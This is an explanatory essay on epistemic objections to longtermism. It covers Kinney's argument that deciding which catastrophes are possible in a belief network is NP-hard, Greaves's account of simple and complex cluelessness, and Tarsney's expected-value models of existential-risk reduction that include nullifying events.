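# David Kinney's intractability argument and the wider epistemic challenge to longtermism

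## Kinney's argument that longtermist reasoning may be computationally intractable

Longtermism is the view that effects on the far future mainly determine what we ought to do. Its defenders argue that if humanity lasts for even a small part of the time that Earth remains habitable, the people alive today are a tiny share of everyone who will ever live, so slightly improving the prospects of all future people may do more good than greatly helping people now. Longtermists usually compare actions by expected value, which is the sum of the values of an action's possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. A project with a one-in-a-thousand chance of saving a million lives, and otherwise no effect, has an expected value of 1,000 lives, so it ranks above a project that is certain to save 900. The same reasoning explains the longtermist interest in existential risk, the risk of human extinction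 or of a comparably permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Extinction in this century would prevent anyone from living in later centuries, so even a very small reduction in its probability can have an enormous expected value.

All this assumes that people can say something useful about effects so far ahead. Tarsney (2019), in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, describes the natural objection that far-future effects may be nearly impossible to predict, so that short-term considerations still determine most of the expected value of our options. Schwitzgebel (2023), in *The Washout Argument Against Longtermism*, defends the stronger claim that nobody can justifiably believe that any action available today will have a non-negligible positive influence on the future a billion or more years from now.

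David Kinney gave the worry a mathematical form in *Longtermism and Computational Complexity*, published on 31 August 2022 on the Effective Altruism (EA) Forum as an entry in the forum's *Criticism and Red Teaming Contest*. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do as much good as possible. Kinney, a philosopher, was then a postdoctoral researcher at Princeton University and now teaches at Washington University in St. Louis. His complaint concerns computing power more than missing evidence. Someone could have a complete theory of how events depend on one another and still be unable, in any feasible amount of time, to work out which catastrophes are possible according to that theory.

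### The three premises

The longtermist premise in Kinney's argument is *Prevent Possible Harms*. According to this premise, for any possible event, however far off, we ought to make sacrifices now to make it less likely or soften its effects if the loss it would cause is large enough. Kinney considers this a core tenet of longtermism as Toby Ord and William MacAskill defend it.

The counterpart, *Don't Prevent Impossible Harms*, is that we have no reason to protect against an event that will not occur, however large the loss would be. For example, a collision between Venus and Earth tomorrow would be catastrophic, but Venus will not leave its orbit, so nobody should spend anything on preventing it. Kinney derives this from the principle that "ought" implies "can", since no one can reduce the likelihood of something that was never going to happen.

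The last premise, *No Efficient Algorithm*, comes from computer science. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than a polynomial in the size of the problem (its square or cube, for example). The premise is that there might be no efficient algorithm that takes a theory of how all possible events are related and some very harmful event, and correctly determines whether the event could occur if the theory is right.

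Together, the premises imply that there might be no efficient algorithm for telling whether we ought to act against a given catastrophe. Kinney concludes that longtermism may not be action-guiding, meaning that an actual agent may not be able to use it to decide what to do in a particular case. To reach this conclusion, he explicitly adds the assumption that a maxim is generally action-guiding only if we can efficiently determine, for any given case, whether it recommends acting. This standard is demanding, since a rule could fail it on contrived cases and still give clear guidance in all the cases people meet.

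Kinney's target is narrower than the title of the post might suggest. He accepts moral concern for people in the distant future and doubts only that it can be turned into instructions. Many critics object that longtermism seems to lead to fanaticism, the willingness to make large sacrifices for a tiny probability of an enormous gain or of averting an enormous loss. Kinney does not share this objection. He writes that if Prevent Possible Harms could feasibly guide action, then we ought to be fanatics.

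### Belief networks and hard problems

To make the argument precise, Kinney represents a theory as a belief network, which is a set of propositions linked by arrows, with probabilities for each proposition given those that point to it (its "parents"). For example, arrows might run from "there is a severe drought" and "grain reserves are low" to "there is a famine". The network would then include a probability of famine for each of the four combinations of drought and reserves.

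Such a network is a very compact way to write down a theory. A hundred yes/no propositions can combine in 2¹⁰⁰ ways, or about 10³⁰. But if no proposition has more than three parents, each needs a table of at most eight rows, so 800 numbers are enough for the whole network. A commenter on the post asked why it should be hard to look up a probability if one already has the full distribution. It can be hard because nobody has the distribution as a list. The network fixes the probability of every combination, but finding the probability of one proposition may require adding up the probabilities of a vast number of combinations.

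Complexity theory studies how fast the work of solving a given kind of problem grows as the problem gets larger. The class P contains the yes/no problems that some algorithm solves in polynomial time. Kinney compares them to reading: if a 400-page book takes ten hours, an 800-page book may take twenty or thirty, but not a thousand. The class NP contains the yes/no problems whose "yes" answers are quick to check, given a suitable hint. One example is deciding whether a list of integers contains a subset that adds up to zero. Finding one may mean trying a huge number of subsets, but checking a proposed subset takes only addition. Everything in P is also in NP, but whether everything in NP is also in P is an open question, known as P versus NP.

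A problem is NP-hard if an efficient algorithm for it would give efficient algorithms for every problem in NP. If P and NP differ, no NP-hard problem has an efficient algorithm that is always correct. Kinney's third premise rests on Gregory Cooper's 1990 proof that deciding whether a given proposition in a belief network has a probability above zero is NP-hard.

### A small example

Suppose three conditions, a, b and c, are independent and each true with probability one half. A catastrophe happens exactly when three clauses all hold: (a or b), (not a or c), and (not b or not c). In the belief network, arrows run from the conditions to the clauses and from the clauses to the catastrophe. One can find the probability of the catastrophe by going through every case.

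| a | b | c | a or b | not a or c | not b or not c | Catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | true | holds | holds | fails | no |
| true | true | false | holds | fails | holds | no |
| true | false | true | holds | holds | holds | yes |
| true | false | false | holds | fails | holds | no |
| false | true | true | holds | holds | fails | no |
| false | true | false | holds | holds | holds | yes |
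| false | false | true | fails | holds | holds | no |
| false | false | false | fails | holds | holds | no |

The probability is 2/8. Adding a fourth clause, (a or c), excludes the case in which only b is true and lowers the probability to 1/8. A fifth clause, (not a or b), excludes the remaining case, so the probability is 0. Each clause alone excludes only a quarter of the cases, and all five are needed to make the catastrophe impossible.

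Checking eight lines is easy, but with 100 conditions the list has about 10³⁰ lines. A machine that checked a billion billion lines per second would need about 40,000 years to finish.

For clauses as short as these, following chains of implications is much better than listing every case. The clause (not a or c) means "if a, then c". If a is true, then c is true, and so b must be false, but the fifth clause requires b whenever a holds. So a is false. In that case (a or b) and (a or c) require both b and c, which (not b or not c) forbids. This method is efficient however many conditions there are in total, provided no clause has more than two. It loses that efficiency with longer clauses, such as (a or b or not c), because ruling out one condition leaves a choice between the others and the chains branch, so the hard cases need clauses with at least three conditions.

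### Checking the formal steps

Some details in Kinney's formal version need repair, although his main results survive. He requires that the probability of each proposition in a belief network equal the sum, over all combinations of its parents' truth values, of its probability given that combination times the probability of the combination. This is the law of total probability, which holds for every probability distribution and every way of drawing the arrows, so it constrains nothing. The standard condition is that the arrows never form a loop and each proposition is independent of its non-descendants given its parents. That independence allows 800 numbers to replace 10³⁰. Kinney's definition of NP is also too loose, because a checker that always answered "no" would satisfy it, and every yes/no problem would then count as NP. The standard definition adds that each true "yes" must have some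 short hint that the checker accepts. Cooper's theorem uses the standard definitions, so neither error affects it.

Cooper's result covers all propositions, but longtermists care only about the terrible ones, whose probabilities might be easier to compute. Kinney rules this out with the premise that no algorithm can identify the very bad propositions from a network's structure and probabilities alone, which he calls *Independence of Bad Outcomes*. His derivation from this premise is rather roundabout, and the same conclusion can be reached more directly. How bad a proposition would be is separate from its place in the network, so any proposition in any network could be the catastrophic one, and the restricted problem is as hard as the general one.

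Another difficulty is that Prevent Possible Harms allows the loss that would justify action to vary from event to event. Knowing that a probability is above zero is therefore not enough to decide whether to act, because the loss might be too small for so unlikely an event. In a network driven by 100 fair conditions, the lowest probability above zero is about 10⁻³⁰. For someone who follows expected value, knowing only that the probability is above zero is enough to justify prevention only if the loss is more than about 10³⁰ times the cost of prevention. Acting on so small a chance of so large a loss is an extreme form of fanaticism.

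A longtermist could take a weaker position by assuming that there is a limit to how bad any event can be and a minimum cost to doing anything about it. They would then only need to determine whether the event's probability exceeds the ratio of that minimum cost to the maximum loss. Kinney replies that this problem is also NP-hard for any threshold between zero and one half, but the proof he gives looks faulty. He argues that an algorithm for the threshold problem would establish that either the proposition or its negation has a probability above the threshold, and that this would solve another problem already known to be NP-hard. But the two probabilities add up to one, so at least one of them exceeds any threshold below one half in every network, and establishing this gives no information about the particular network being studied.

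The result itself is correct and has a simple proof. Let p be the unknown probability of the catastrophe and e the threshold. Add to the network an independent coin that lands heads with probability e, and a new proposition that is true if the catastrophe occurs or the coin lands heads. The new proposition has probability e + (1 − e)p, which exceeds e exactly when p exceeds zero. With a threshold of 0.01, this probability is about 0.134 in the version of the example where the catastrophe has probability 1/8, and exactly 0.01 in the version where it is impossible. So anyone who could efficiently answer the threshold question could efficiently answer Cooper's question too. Limits on harms and costs therefore do not remove the problem.

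Treating "possible" as "has a probability above zero" is also a philosophical step. If a bus is equally likely to arrive at any instant between three and four o'clock, its probability of arriving at exactly 3:30 is zero, even though it could arrive then. If arriving at that instant would be terrible, blocking the road might make sense. Kinney grants that this is a deep problem, but he answers that a longtermist who relies on it needs to supply a decision theory for determining which events of probability zero deserve costly precautions and how to weigh these events against ordinary risks.

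### Estimates in place of exact answers

The threshold proof depends on very fine distinctions. With 100 fair conditions, the answer may depend on whether a probability is exactly 0.01 or larger by 10⁻³⁰. Hardly anyone deciding what to do about a risk needs that much precision, and an estimate would be enough. In 1993 Paul Dagum and Michael Luby showed that good estimates are available for the probability of a proposition when it is not conditioned on any evidence. In their simulation method, a computer draws a truth value for each proposition that has no parents, then for the propositions that depend on those, and so on through the network. After many runs, the share in which the catastrophe occurs is an estimate of its probability. The time needed grows only polynomially with the size of the network and the precision wanted.

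Probabilities are harder to estimate when they are conditional on evidence. Longtermists need such estimates because they want to know how probable a catastrophe is given what has already happened. The obvious way to simulate this is to keep only the runs that match the observations. If the observations had a prior probability of one in a billion, a billion runs yield one usable run on average. Other methods do much better on many networks, but Dagum and Luby also proved that no estimation method is efficient for every network and every body of evidence (on an assumption close to P ≠ NP). In 1997 they did find an efficient method that handles evidence, provided the network contains no extreme probabilities, so that no combination of propositions is either impossible or certain. Kinney points out that a longtermist who assumes this can no longer distinguish possible catastrophes from impossible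 ones, and will need limits on harms and costs to avoid spending increasing amounts on increasingly unlikely disasters.

He adds that sampling takes more computing as the margin of error shrinks, because the number of samples grows with the inverse square of the error. If one minute of computing gives an estimate to within 0.05, then an error of 0.025 takes four minutes, and an error of 0.0001 takes 250,000 minutes, or about 174 days. This is the weakest part of the reply. Growth with the square is polynomial, so the procedure is efficient by Kinney's own definition, and because the runs are independent, a thousand computers would finish the job in a little over four hours. No feasible number of runs can distinguish a probability of zero from one of 10⁻³⁰, but someone who ignores probabilities that small doesn't need to. The problem with evidence is more serious, since it remains even when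 a rough answer would be good enough.

### Whether P versus NP is still open

Kinney writes that his argument applies only if P and NP differ. His evidence that they do is a survey of experts, which he acknowledges is awkward because he advises readers to distrust such surveys about catastrophes. He suggests that longtermists put some effort into settling whether P equals NP.

The P versus NP problem was still open in early December 2026, after a year in which AI systems had proved many famous conjectures. On 3 December, Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post on a blog by two computer scientists, described it as "the biggest open problem in all of mathematics". The closest recent result is a proof of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, recounts that Anthropic and OpenAI each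 released a proof on 23 November, and that researchers had thought of the problem since the late 1970s as a warm-up for P versus NP. Basu and Sabin (2026), in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets too dangerous*, quote Aaronson as feeling "in my bones" that a proof of P ≠ NP is not far off. Lance Fortnow, however, in Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), expects that such a proof will take new techniques that AI will not come up with on its own.

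Settling whether P = NP would matter less to longtermists than Kinney's conditional suggests. Most computer scientists believe that P ≠ NP, and a proof would confirm his assumption, but it would rule out only polynomial-time algorithms for the general problem. In a reply to a commenter, Kinney wrote that unless P = NP, the time for inference will grow exponentially with the size of the network. That does not follow, because there are rates of growth between the polynomial and the exponential. Fortnow's post mentions an algorithm that refutes the exponential time hypothesis, the conjecture that problems built from three-condition clauses require exponential time, though he predicts that the algorithm will never beat the solvers already in use. A proof that P = NP might not help forecasters either, because, as Basu and Sabin note, it would not necessarily supply a method fast enough to use.

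### What Kinney recommends

Kinney advises effective altruists to return to helping people who are in danger now. His model is Peter Singer's 1972 thought experiment, in which a passer-by can save a child from drowning in a shallow pond but would ruin their clothes. The child is in plain view and the rescue will almost certainly work, so the duty to help does not depend on any difficult prediction. Kinney thinks the same holds for much of what affluent people could do for the global poor. His advice also allows large efforts against climate change and nuclear war, because both threaten people alive today.

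Kinney recommends that people who still want to work on future catastrophes build models instead of collecting forecasts. He is sceptical of expert surveys and of platforms such as Metaculus, which pool many people's predictions, because a bare probability doesn't show that the forecaster could have computed it from their other beliefs. He contrasts these with climate science, where researchers can run models based on data, and the models consistently give extremely harmful warming a positive probability. He sees nothing comparable behind predictions of a catastrophe from AI. In his view, someone who suspects that a complex system could fail disastrously should model it, compare the model with the data and refine it before using it to assign a probability. He wrote in the comments under the post that before donors and governments incur massive costs to prevent an event that has never happened,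 they should ask for a demonstrably tractable model of the system that would produce it.

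## Greaves on cluelessness and the direction of long-run effects

Unlimited computing power would solve Kinney's problem, but we would still need evidence to calculate from, and evidence about the distant future often supports opposite conclusions. In *Cluelessness* (2016), the Oxford philosopher Hilary Greaves distinguishes two kinds of ignorance about remote effects and argues that only one of them threatens our ability to choose well.

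### Remote effects and simple cluelessness

This worry goes back at least to 1903, when G. E. Moore saw that anyone who judges acts by their consequences must assume that an act's remote effects won't reverse the judgment its near effects suggest. He thought this assumption might be safe, because an act's effects seem to become trivial over time. James Lenman argued in 2000 that it is not safe, and that we therefore have almost no idea which acts have the best consequences.

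Greaves agrees with Lenman that the effects don't fade over time. Suppose she stops on her way home to help an old lady across the road. This slightly changes the timing of the rest of both their journeys, so they delay or hurry other people by a few seconds. Some of those people will conceive a child that day, and a delay of a few seconds almost certainly means a different sperm fertilises the egg. Everything that child does, and everything that follows from it, then traces back to the crossing.

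The good and bad effects do not cancel out either. Suppose the crossing does one unit of good and has 10,000 independent side effects, each equally likely to add or subtract one unit. On average, the side effects will leave a net gain or loss of about 80 units, and the probability that helping turns out better overall is only about 50.4%. With a million side effects, the average net gain or loss rises to about 800 units and the probability is even closer to 50%.

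Greaves calls this simple cluelessness, and she thinks it is not a problem for anyone who compares acts by expected value. Helping the old lady could lead to the birth of a murderous dictator in the 22nd century, but so could walking past her, and nothing makes either story more plausible than the other. If each has probability p and the dictator would do harm H, then both options have an expected harm of pH, which cancels out when they are compared. Helping therefore keeps its advantage of one unit in expected value, although the actual remote effects will almost certainly be much larger than one unit.

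This reasoning needs a principle of indifference, which assigns equal probabilities to possibilities that the evidence does not distinguish. Lenman rejects the principle, which does lead to contradictions in its general form. If all you know is that someone will take a book from a shelf, the probability that its cover is red is 1/2 when the alternatives are "red" and "not red", but 1/10 when they are ten colours. Greaves replies that such cases refute only the unrestricted principle. Medical researchers commonly start from a prior that favours no hypothesis, so a person who refused all reasoning from indifference would have no grounds for trusting a doctor's reading of a test. The two dictator stories also match detail for detail, unlike the two ways of listing colours.

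In practice, the possible effects of two options rarely match perfectly. Friederich (2025), in *Causation, Cluelessness, and the Long Term*, points out that someone who helps the old lady across the road is more likely to befriend her, or to fall in love with her son. He would count cluelessness as simple whenever we have no reason to expect substantially better unforeseeable effects from one option than from the other. Under this looser test, the crossing is still a case of simple cluelessness, as Greaves holds. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* rejects that verdict, arguing that her distinction between simple and complex cluelessness fails and that cluelessness is a worse problem than she believes.

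### Complex cluelessness and the bednets

Complex cluelessness between options A and B requires that we have some reasons to think the unforeseeable effects of A would systematically tend to be substantially better than those of B, that we have some reasons to think the reverse, and that it is unclear how to weigh the two sets of reasons against each other.

Greaves's main example is the Against Malaria Foundation, a charity that distributes insecticide-treated bednets. Charity evaluators rank it highly because it prevents many deaths of young children at low cost. Their standard calculation counts the benefit to each child of living for perhaps another 60 years but leaves out the effects on everyone else, which together may be far larger.

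When a child survives, the population gains a person and later perhaps that person's children. But parents who expect their children to survive may have fewer of them, so the population could end up either larger or smaller. Whether a larger population would be good is also disputed, since more people put more strain on the environment but also produce more inventions. Foreign funding for health services may also have political effects, since governments may provide less and citizens may demand less of them.

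The principle of indifference does not help here. The case for thinking the world overpopulated and the case for thinking it underpopulated rest on different arguments and evidence, whereas the two dictator stories were mirror images of each other. Being unable to decide between the two cases is no reason to give each exactly half of one's confidence.

### When the evidence fixes no single probability

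Greaves suggests that a rational person in this position may need imprecise probabilities, which means using a set of probability assignments instead of a single one. The set contains every assignment that the evidence leaves equally acceptable.

Suppose a donation saves 100 lives directly, and its side effects on population are either as good as saving another 1,000 lives or as bad as losing 1,000. If p is the probability that the side effects are good, the expected value of donating is 100 + 1,000p − 1,000(1 − p), or 2,000p − 900. Donating is better than doing nothing if p is above 0.45 and worse if p is lower. If the evidence allows any value of p from 0.3 to 0.7, the expected value ranges from −300 to +500 lives, and neither option is better.

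If the options were exactly equal, a small bonus to one would decide between them. Here, a bonus of 50 extra lives moves the range to between −250 and +550, so the options remain incomparable. Greaves makes a similar contrast with Buridan's ass, the donkey in the fable that starves between two equally good bales of hay. Most people would happily pick either bale, but many feel deeply uneasy about giving away much of their income when they can't tell whether it will help.

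Mogensen (2019), in *Maximal cluelessness*, takes this line of thought furthest. He uses the maximality rule, which permits an option unless some alternative has a higher expected value on every admissible probability assignment. He applies it to a choice between donating to the Against Malaria Foundation, which funds bednets, and Make-A-Wish, which grants wishes to seriously ill children. An average wish costs about $7,500, while GiveWell, a charity evaluator, estimated in 2018 that the bednets saved the life of a child under five for about $4,500. Mogensen argues that a donor who cares only about doing the most good still need not prefer either charity to the other.

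The argument depends on how much the long run matters. Mogensen cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom's estimate that lowering the risk of human extinction by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least 100 million lives. At that rate, a change in extinction risk of one in 10¹⁶ is worth one life. Bednets affect population, economic growth, the environment and the pace of invention, all of which could change the risk by more than that in either direction. The two charities are incomparable if there is at least one admissible assignment on which the bednets raise the risk enough to cancel the lives they save.

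Mogensen suspects that the same holds for projects aimed directly at the far future. No one can observe whether they achieve their ultimate goals, so he doubts that the maximality rule would require anyone to support them. If he is right, an impartial donor is not required to choose either longtermist projects or ordinary global health charities.

He acknowledges that there is no accepted theory of how widely a rational person's probabilities should spread, so he relies on the intuition that ours should spread far enough. The rule also has awkward results, as a pair of bets devised by the philosopher Adam Elga shows. Suppose the admissible probabilities of rain run from 0.1 to 0.8. One bet pays $15 if it stays dry and loses $10 if it rains. A second bet, offered immediately afterwards, pays $15 if it rains and loses $10 if it stays dry. Taking both guarantees a profit of $5, but each has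 a negative expected value on some admissible probability, so the rule permits turning down both.

A stricter rule permits only options that are best on at least one admissible assignment. This might exclude Make-A-Wish once there are more than two options. For example, if bednets are harmful because they increase population, funding family planning might be better than either charity. Mogensen doubts that we know enough about the side effects of family planning to be sure. He is inclined to believe the usual effective altruist rankings, but he knows of no decision theory that supports them and properly accounts for both the long run and our uncertainty.

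### Matters of degree and fragile probabilities

Friederich thinks the bednet problem is more tractable than this suggests. He describes the line between simple and complex cluelessness as somewhat "vague and gradual", and connects it with how easily changes in circumstances would break a causal link. A light switch turns on a lamp in almost any weather, but helping an old lady leads to a particular birth only if countless other details fall into place. We can ignore fragile links like the second, while researchers can study the pattern left by links that hold across many circumstances.

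GiveWell has examined four such patterns for the Against Malaria Foundation: insecticide resistance in mosquitoes, damage to local markets for nets, unequal treatment within communities, and the diversion of skilled workers from more urgent jobs. It judged that none was likely to outweigh the benefits. On overpopulation, Friederich points to the decades in which life expectancy rose and extreme poverty fell without the collapse that some writers had predicted. This is good evidence about effects over years or decades, but it provides little information about changes in extinction risk of one in 10¹⁶, on which Mogensen's argument depends.

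A more radical reply is to do without imprecise probabilities. Greaves concedes that a rational person may have to settle on a precise probability and then choose by expected value. Trammell (2019), in *Simplifying cluelessness*, sketches a formal account of cluelessness that does not require imprecision. On one version of this approach, clueless people have precise but fragile probabilities, which a little new evidence or reflection could change a great deal. Someone may assign 0.5 both to heads on the next toss of a coin already tossed thousands of times and to the claim that population growth is good, but an afternoon's reading is likely to change only the second probability.

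In the example above, a donor with p = 0.5 should donate, for an expected gain of 100 lives. But suppose a study would move p to either 0.3 or 0.7, with equal probability. The donor could wait for the result and donate only if p rises to 0.7, where the expected gain is 500 lives. Since there is a 50% chance of that result, waiting has an expected gain of 250 lives, so the study is worth 150 lives if it costs nothing and the delay does no harm. Fragility therefore gives the donor a reason to investigate, but if no investigation is possible, the donor still has a best guess to act on.

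However, a donor with p = 0.44 should keep the money, and the evidence may give no reason to prefer 0.5 to 0.44. Defenders of precise probabilities have to accept that a somewhat arbitrary judgment can determine whether the donor should give. Greaves's own doubts give them some support. She observes that choosing a degree, having children and going to war all meet her three conditions, and that most people make everyday decisions of this kind without feeling paralysed. She suggests that either donors should be less troubled by cluelessness or her conditions do not identify what troubles them.

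### Why Greaves looks further ahead

In a 2020 lecture, which Friederich discusses, Greaves responded to the problem of cluelessness by recommending that people choose actions mainly for their expected long-term consequences, such as a lower risk of extinction or of a permanent dystopia. If long-run effects largely determine the value of bednets too, donors who choose bednets still face the problem, so it may be better to choose projects that target the long run from the start. The same point counts against Kinney's advice to return to near-term charity.

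Greaves and MacAskill (2021), in *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, develop this view and deny that cluelessness refutes it. They agree that nobody can foresee whether funding AI safety research will lead to the birth of an unusually good or bad person centuries from now. They argue that those possibilities cancel in expectation, but that the research also has an intended effect, and it would be too pessimistic to insist that success is no more likely than making things worse.

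To answer the charge that their probabilities are arbitrary, Greaves and MacAskill look for a lower bound on the expected benefit of spending on AI safety. They assume at least a 0.1% chance of an AI catastrophe as bad as extinction within a century, and that $1 billion of careful spending would prevent at least 1% of such catastrophes. Together, these assumptions imply that the spending lowers the probability of catastrophe by at least one in 100,000. If the future would otherwise contain 10²⁴ people, each $100 does as much expected good as saving a trillion lives. If it would contain only 10¹⁴ people, each $100 still does as much expected good as saving 100 lives.

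Bednets do more good only under much more pessimistic assumptions. With 10¹⁴ future people, a 0.001% chance of catastrophe and spending that prevents only 0.001% of catastrophes, $100 is worth 0.001 lives, which is fewer than it would save if spent on bednets. Greaves and MacAskill consider this combination unreasonable. They also doubt that it belongs in any reasonable set of imprecise probabilities, though they are less sure of that.

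These figures allow for the benefit being small, but complex cluelessness is about whether the effect is good or bad. If a project has probability q of preventing a catastrophe and r of causing one, its expected benefit is proportional to q − r. A larger future magnifies the gain and the loss equally, so if r exceeds q on some admissible probability assignment, the expected benefit on that assignment is negative however large the future is. A critic who uses imprecise probabilities needs to claim only that the evidence does not rule out such an assignment, not that the project will probably backfire.

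Friederich gives reasons to take that possibility seriously. Cutting nuclear stockpiles could weaken retaliation and make a first strike more tempting. Research on dangerous pathogens could help prevent a pandemic or start one through a laboratory leak. A cautious AI developer that tries to stay ahead of reckless rivals could bring about dangerous systems before anyone knows how to make them safe. Researchers can check a bednet charity's record for side effects, but efforts to prevent extinction have no comparable record. He concludes that aiming at the long term does not avoid complex cluelessness and can make it worse.

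As a fallback, Greaves and MacAskill suggest that society could fund research into which long-term projects work, or invest its money until a good opportunity appears. They argue that to defeat their case, an objection would have to show both that nothing available now makes a worthwhile difference and that nothing ever will. That is difficult for an objection that efforts have too little effect. It is less difficult for an objection about whether the effects are good or bad, because the value of research and savings depends on how later people use them.

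### Possibilities nobody has thought of

In 2025 the debate turned to unawareness, the failure to conceive of some possibilities that matter to a choice. DiGiovanni (2025), in *3. Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, argues that we cannot conceive of many of the relevant futures, so ordinary expected value is a poor guide for someone who cares impartially about all consequences. He replaces it with an "unawareness-inclusive" expected value, but argues that its estimates are too imprecise to rank any strategy above another and that impartial altruists should therefore suspend judgment.

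Proponents of this argument consider it a deeper problem than Greaves's. Her donor knows the arguments about population but can't weigh them. A donor who is unaware of something important may weigh every known argument correctly and still get the direction wrong. Greaves and MacAskill give the example of longtermists in the Middle Ages, who would probably not have thought of hastening the scientific and industrial revolutions and might instead have tried to spread Christianity, perhaps by violence.

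They do not think this calls for a new theory. In their view, overlooking a relevant distinction is like lacking any other information. It may lead to a worse choice, but it does not make the choice irrational. Possibilities that nobody has thought of can go into a "catchall" state with its own probability. And if the best options have not occurred to us, we can still compare the ones that have. They give the same answer in their chapter of *Essays on Longtermism* (2025), edited by Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad.

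The catchall needs a value as well as a probability, and they give no method for finding one. Suppose the known possibilities have a combined probability of 0.9 and an average value of 100 lives, and the catchall has probability 0.1 and average value V. The expected value is then 90 + 0.1V, which is negative if V is below −900. If V could reasonably lie anywhere between −10,000 and +10,000, the expected value lies between −910 and +1,090. The catchall fits unawareness into the usual formula, but the result could be positive or negative, so the formula no longer determines what to do.

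Setting V to zero, on the ground that unknown benefits and harms are equally likely, would restore guidance by treating unawareness as simple cluelessness. But there are conflicting reasons to expect an imbalance. Unforeseen harms of new technologies may tend to outweigh unforeseen benefits, while a bias towards inaction may make people quicker to notice arguments against a project than arguments for it. Someone who favours precise probabilities can treat these reasons as evidence, adjust V and still get guidance, but someone who thinks the evidence supports no particular adjustment is back in complex cluelessness. The dispute over imprecise probabilities therefore matters as much here as it does for bednets.

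Past successes offer some evidence about V. An altruist in 1800 might have guessed that peace, wisdom and cooperative institutions would serve the future well, and that guess looks sensible today. But we can judge it only by the two centuries or so since, and longtermists care about far longer periods.

Even if the argument succeeds, we still have other moral reasons to act. *Cluelessness: Summary of the argument, why it matters, and counterarguments* stresses that the argument does not imply that nothing we do matters. In *Resolving radical cluelessness with metanormative bracketing* (2025), DiGiovanni explores acting on those other reasons by setting aside any moral view that gives no guidance in the case at hand and following the rest.

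A related proposal applies bracketing to consequences, so that a donor ignores the effects about which they are clueless and compares the options by the rest. For bednets, this could mean ignoring the effects on population and counting the children saved, which favours donating. But the answer depends on how the donor divides up the consequences. If each child's survival and its effects on population count as one consequence, the donor is clueless about that combined consequence and would ignore the lives saved as well.

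## Tarsney and Thorstad on how much the far future is worth in expectation

Even if a donor could settle every question Greaves raises, they would still need to know how large the long-run benefits are. Tarsney and the philosopher David Thorstad address this question while granting longtermists that we should compare options by expected value and that future people's welfare counts as much as ours. They ask whether the far future still matters most once the calculation includes later events that could undo what the donor achieves.

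### A million dollars for health or for survival

Tarsney compares two ways of spending $1 million. Spending it on public health in poor countries yields about 10,000 healthy life-years, if saving a life costs about $3,000 and adds 30 healthy years. The other option is reducing existential risk, for example through research on new pathogens. For this option, he counts only effects more than 1,000 years from now.

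Tarsney's estimate of what the second million achieves is deliberately low. He supposes that if all of humanity worked on nothing but survival for the next thousand years, the probability of lasting that long would rise by at least one percentage point. The donation pays for about 20,000 of the 10¹⁶ hours of work available in that time, so its proportional share of that percentage point is a 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ increase in the probability of survival.

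Tarsney uses the term "exogenous nullifying event" for anything that later settles whether a civilisation exists, so that having survived the first thousand years makes no further difference. A negative event might be a later catastrophe that destroys the civilisation the donation saved. In a positive event, another intelligent species could evolve on Earth or arrive from elsewhere, so there would have been a civilisation even if humanity had died out.

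If such events arrive at a constant rate of r per year, the probability that none has happened after t years is e⁻ʳᵗ, so r works like a discount rate. With r at 0.001, a benefit 1,000 years into the far future counts for 37% of its full value, and one 10,000 years in counts for about 0.005%.

In the simpler of Tarsney's two models, the steady-state model, humanity never leaves the solar system and life on Earth stays as valuable as it is now. Let p be the change in the probability of survival, y the value of civilisation per year (6 billion healthy life-years) and T the time until Earth becomes uninhabitable (500 million years). The expected value of the donation is then

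p × y × ∫₀ᵀ e⁻ʳᵗ dt = p × y × (1 − e⁻ʳᵀ) / r.

Since p × y is only 0.00012 healthy life-years per year, the effect has to last about 83 million years on average to match the 10,000 healthy life-years from public health. For that, r must be below about 1.2 × 10⁻⁸ per year. Tarsney considers this extremely demanding, because the chance of another intelligent species evolving on Earth may alone exceed that rate. Even if r were zero, the donation would do only six times as much good as public health.

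These results are sensitive to the cautious inputs. If $1 million lowered the risk by one in ten billion, and the future solar system held 100 times as much value as today, the donation would have the higher expected value whenever r was below about 0.006.

### What space settlement adds

The cubic-growth model assumes that humanity starts to settle other stars in a thousand years and expands in all directions at a tenth of the speed of light. It also assumes that each star supports 300 million people on average. The number of stars within reach grows with the cube of time (more slowly once settlers leave the dense Milky Way), and so does the value of each year.

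Exponential decay eventually outpaces cubic growth, but this happens later when r is lower. The integral of t³e⁻ʳᵗ over all future time is 6/r⁴, so where this term dominates, dividing r by 10 multiplies the value of the donation by 10,000. The table shows the donation's value as a multiple of the value of public health.

| Nullifying events per year (r) | Without space settlement | With space settlement |
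|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 0.000012 | 0.00034 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 0.00012 | 3.3 |
| 10⁻⁵ | 0.0012 | 33,200 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 0.012 | 47 million |
| 10⁻⁸ | 1.2 | 450 billion |

With settlement, the donation has the higher expected value if r is below about 0.000135 per year, or 1.3% per century. Tarsney finds this plausible but far from obvious. The time horizon may also be shorter than longtermists tend to suggest. At r = 10⁻⁵, 99% of the donation's value comes within about a million years.

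Both models assume that the donation lowers the risk and that survival is good. Tarsney considers a civilisation that lasts but drifts between good and terrible conditions, so that the expected value of its survival is close to zero. He doubts that the value would be so close to zero, because the good and the bad would have to balance almost exactly. His answer works only for someone with precise probabilities, which Greaves does not assume in her account of complex cluelessness.

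### Small credences and large payoffs

A single best guess for each input is misleading when the inputs are so uncertain. Tarsney therefore asks how little confidence in favourable assumptions a reasonable person could have, and proposes these minimums:

- one in 1,000 that humanity will settle the stars;
- one in 1,000, given settlement, that r is at most 10⁻⁶;
- one in 100, given settlement, that the expansion runs at 80% of the speed of light or more;
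- one in a million, given settlement, that each star will power computers running simulated minds, with as much welfare as 10²⁵ happy human lives at a time.

Even if all the remaining confidence goes to unfavourable values, the donation is worth at least 1.6 × 10¹¹ times as much as public health in expectation. The first two minimums are enough to make it worth more than public health. Together they give a one-in-a-million probability to a future in which the donation is worth 47 million times as much, which adds about 47 times the value of public health to the donation's expected value.

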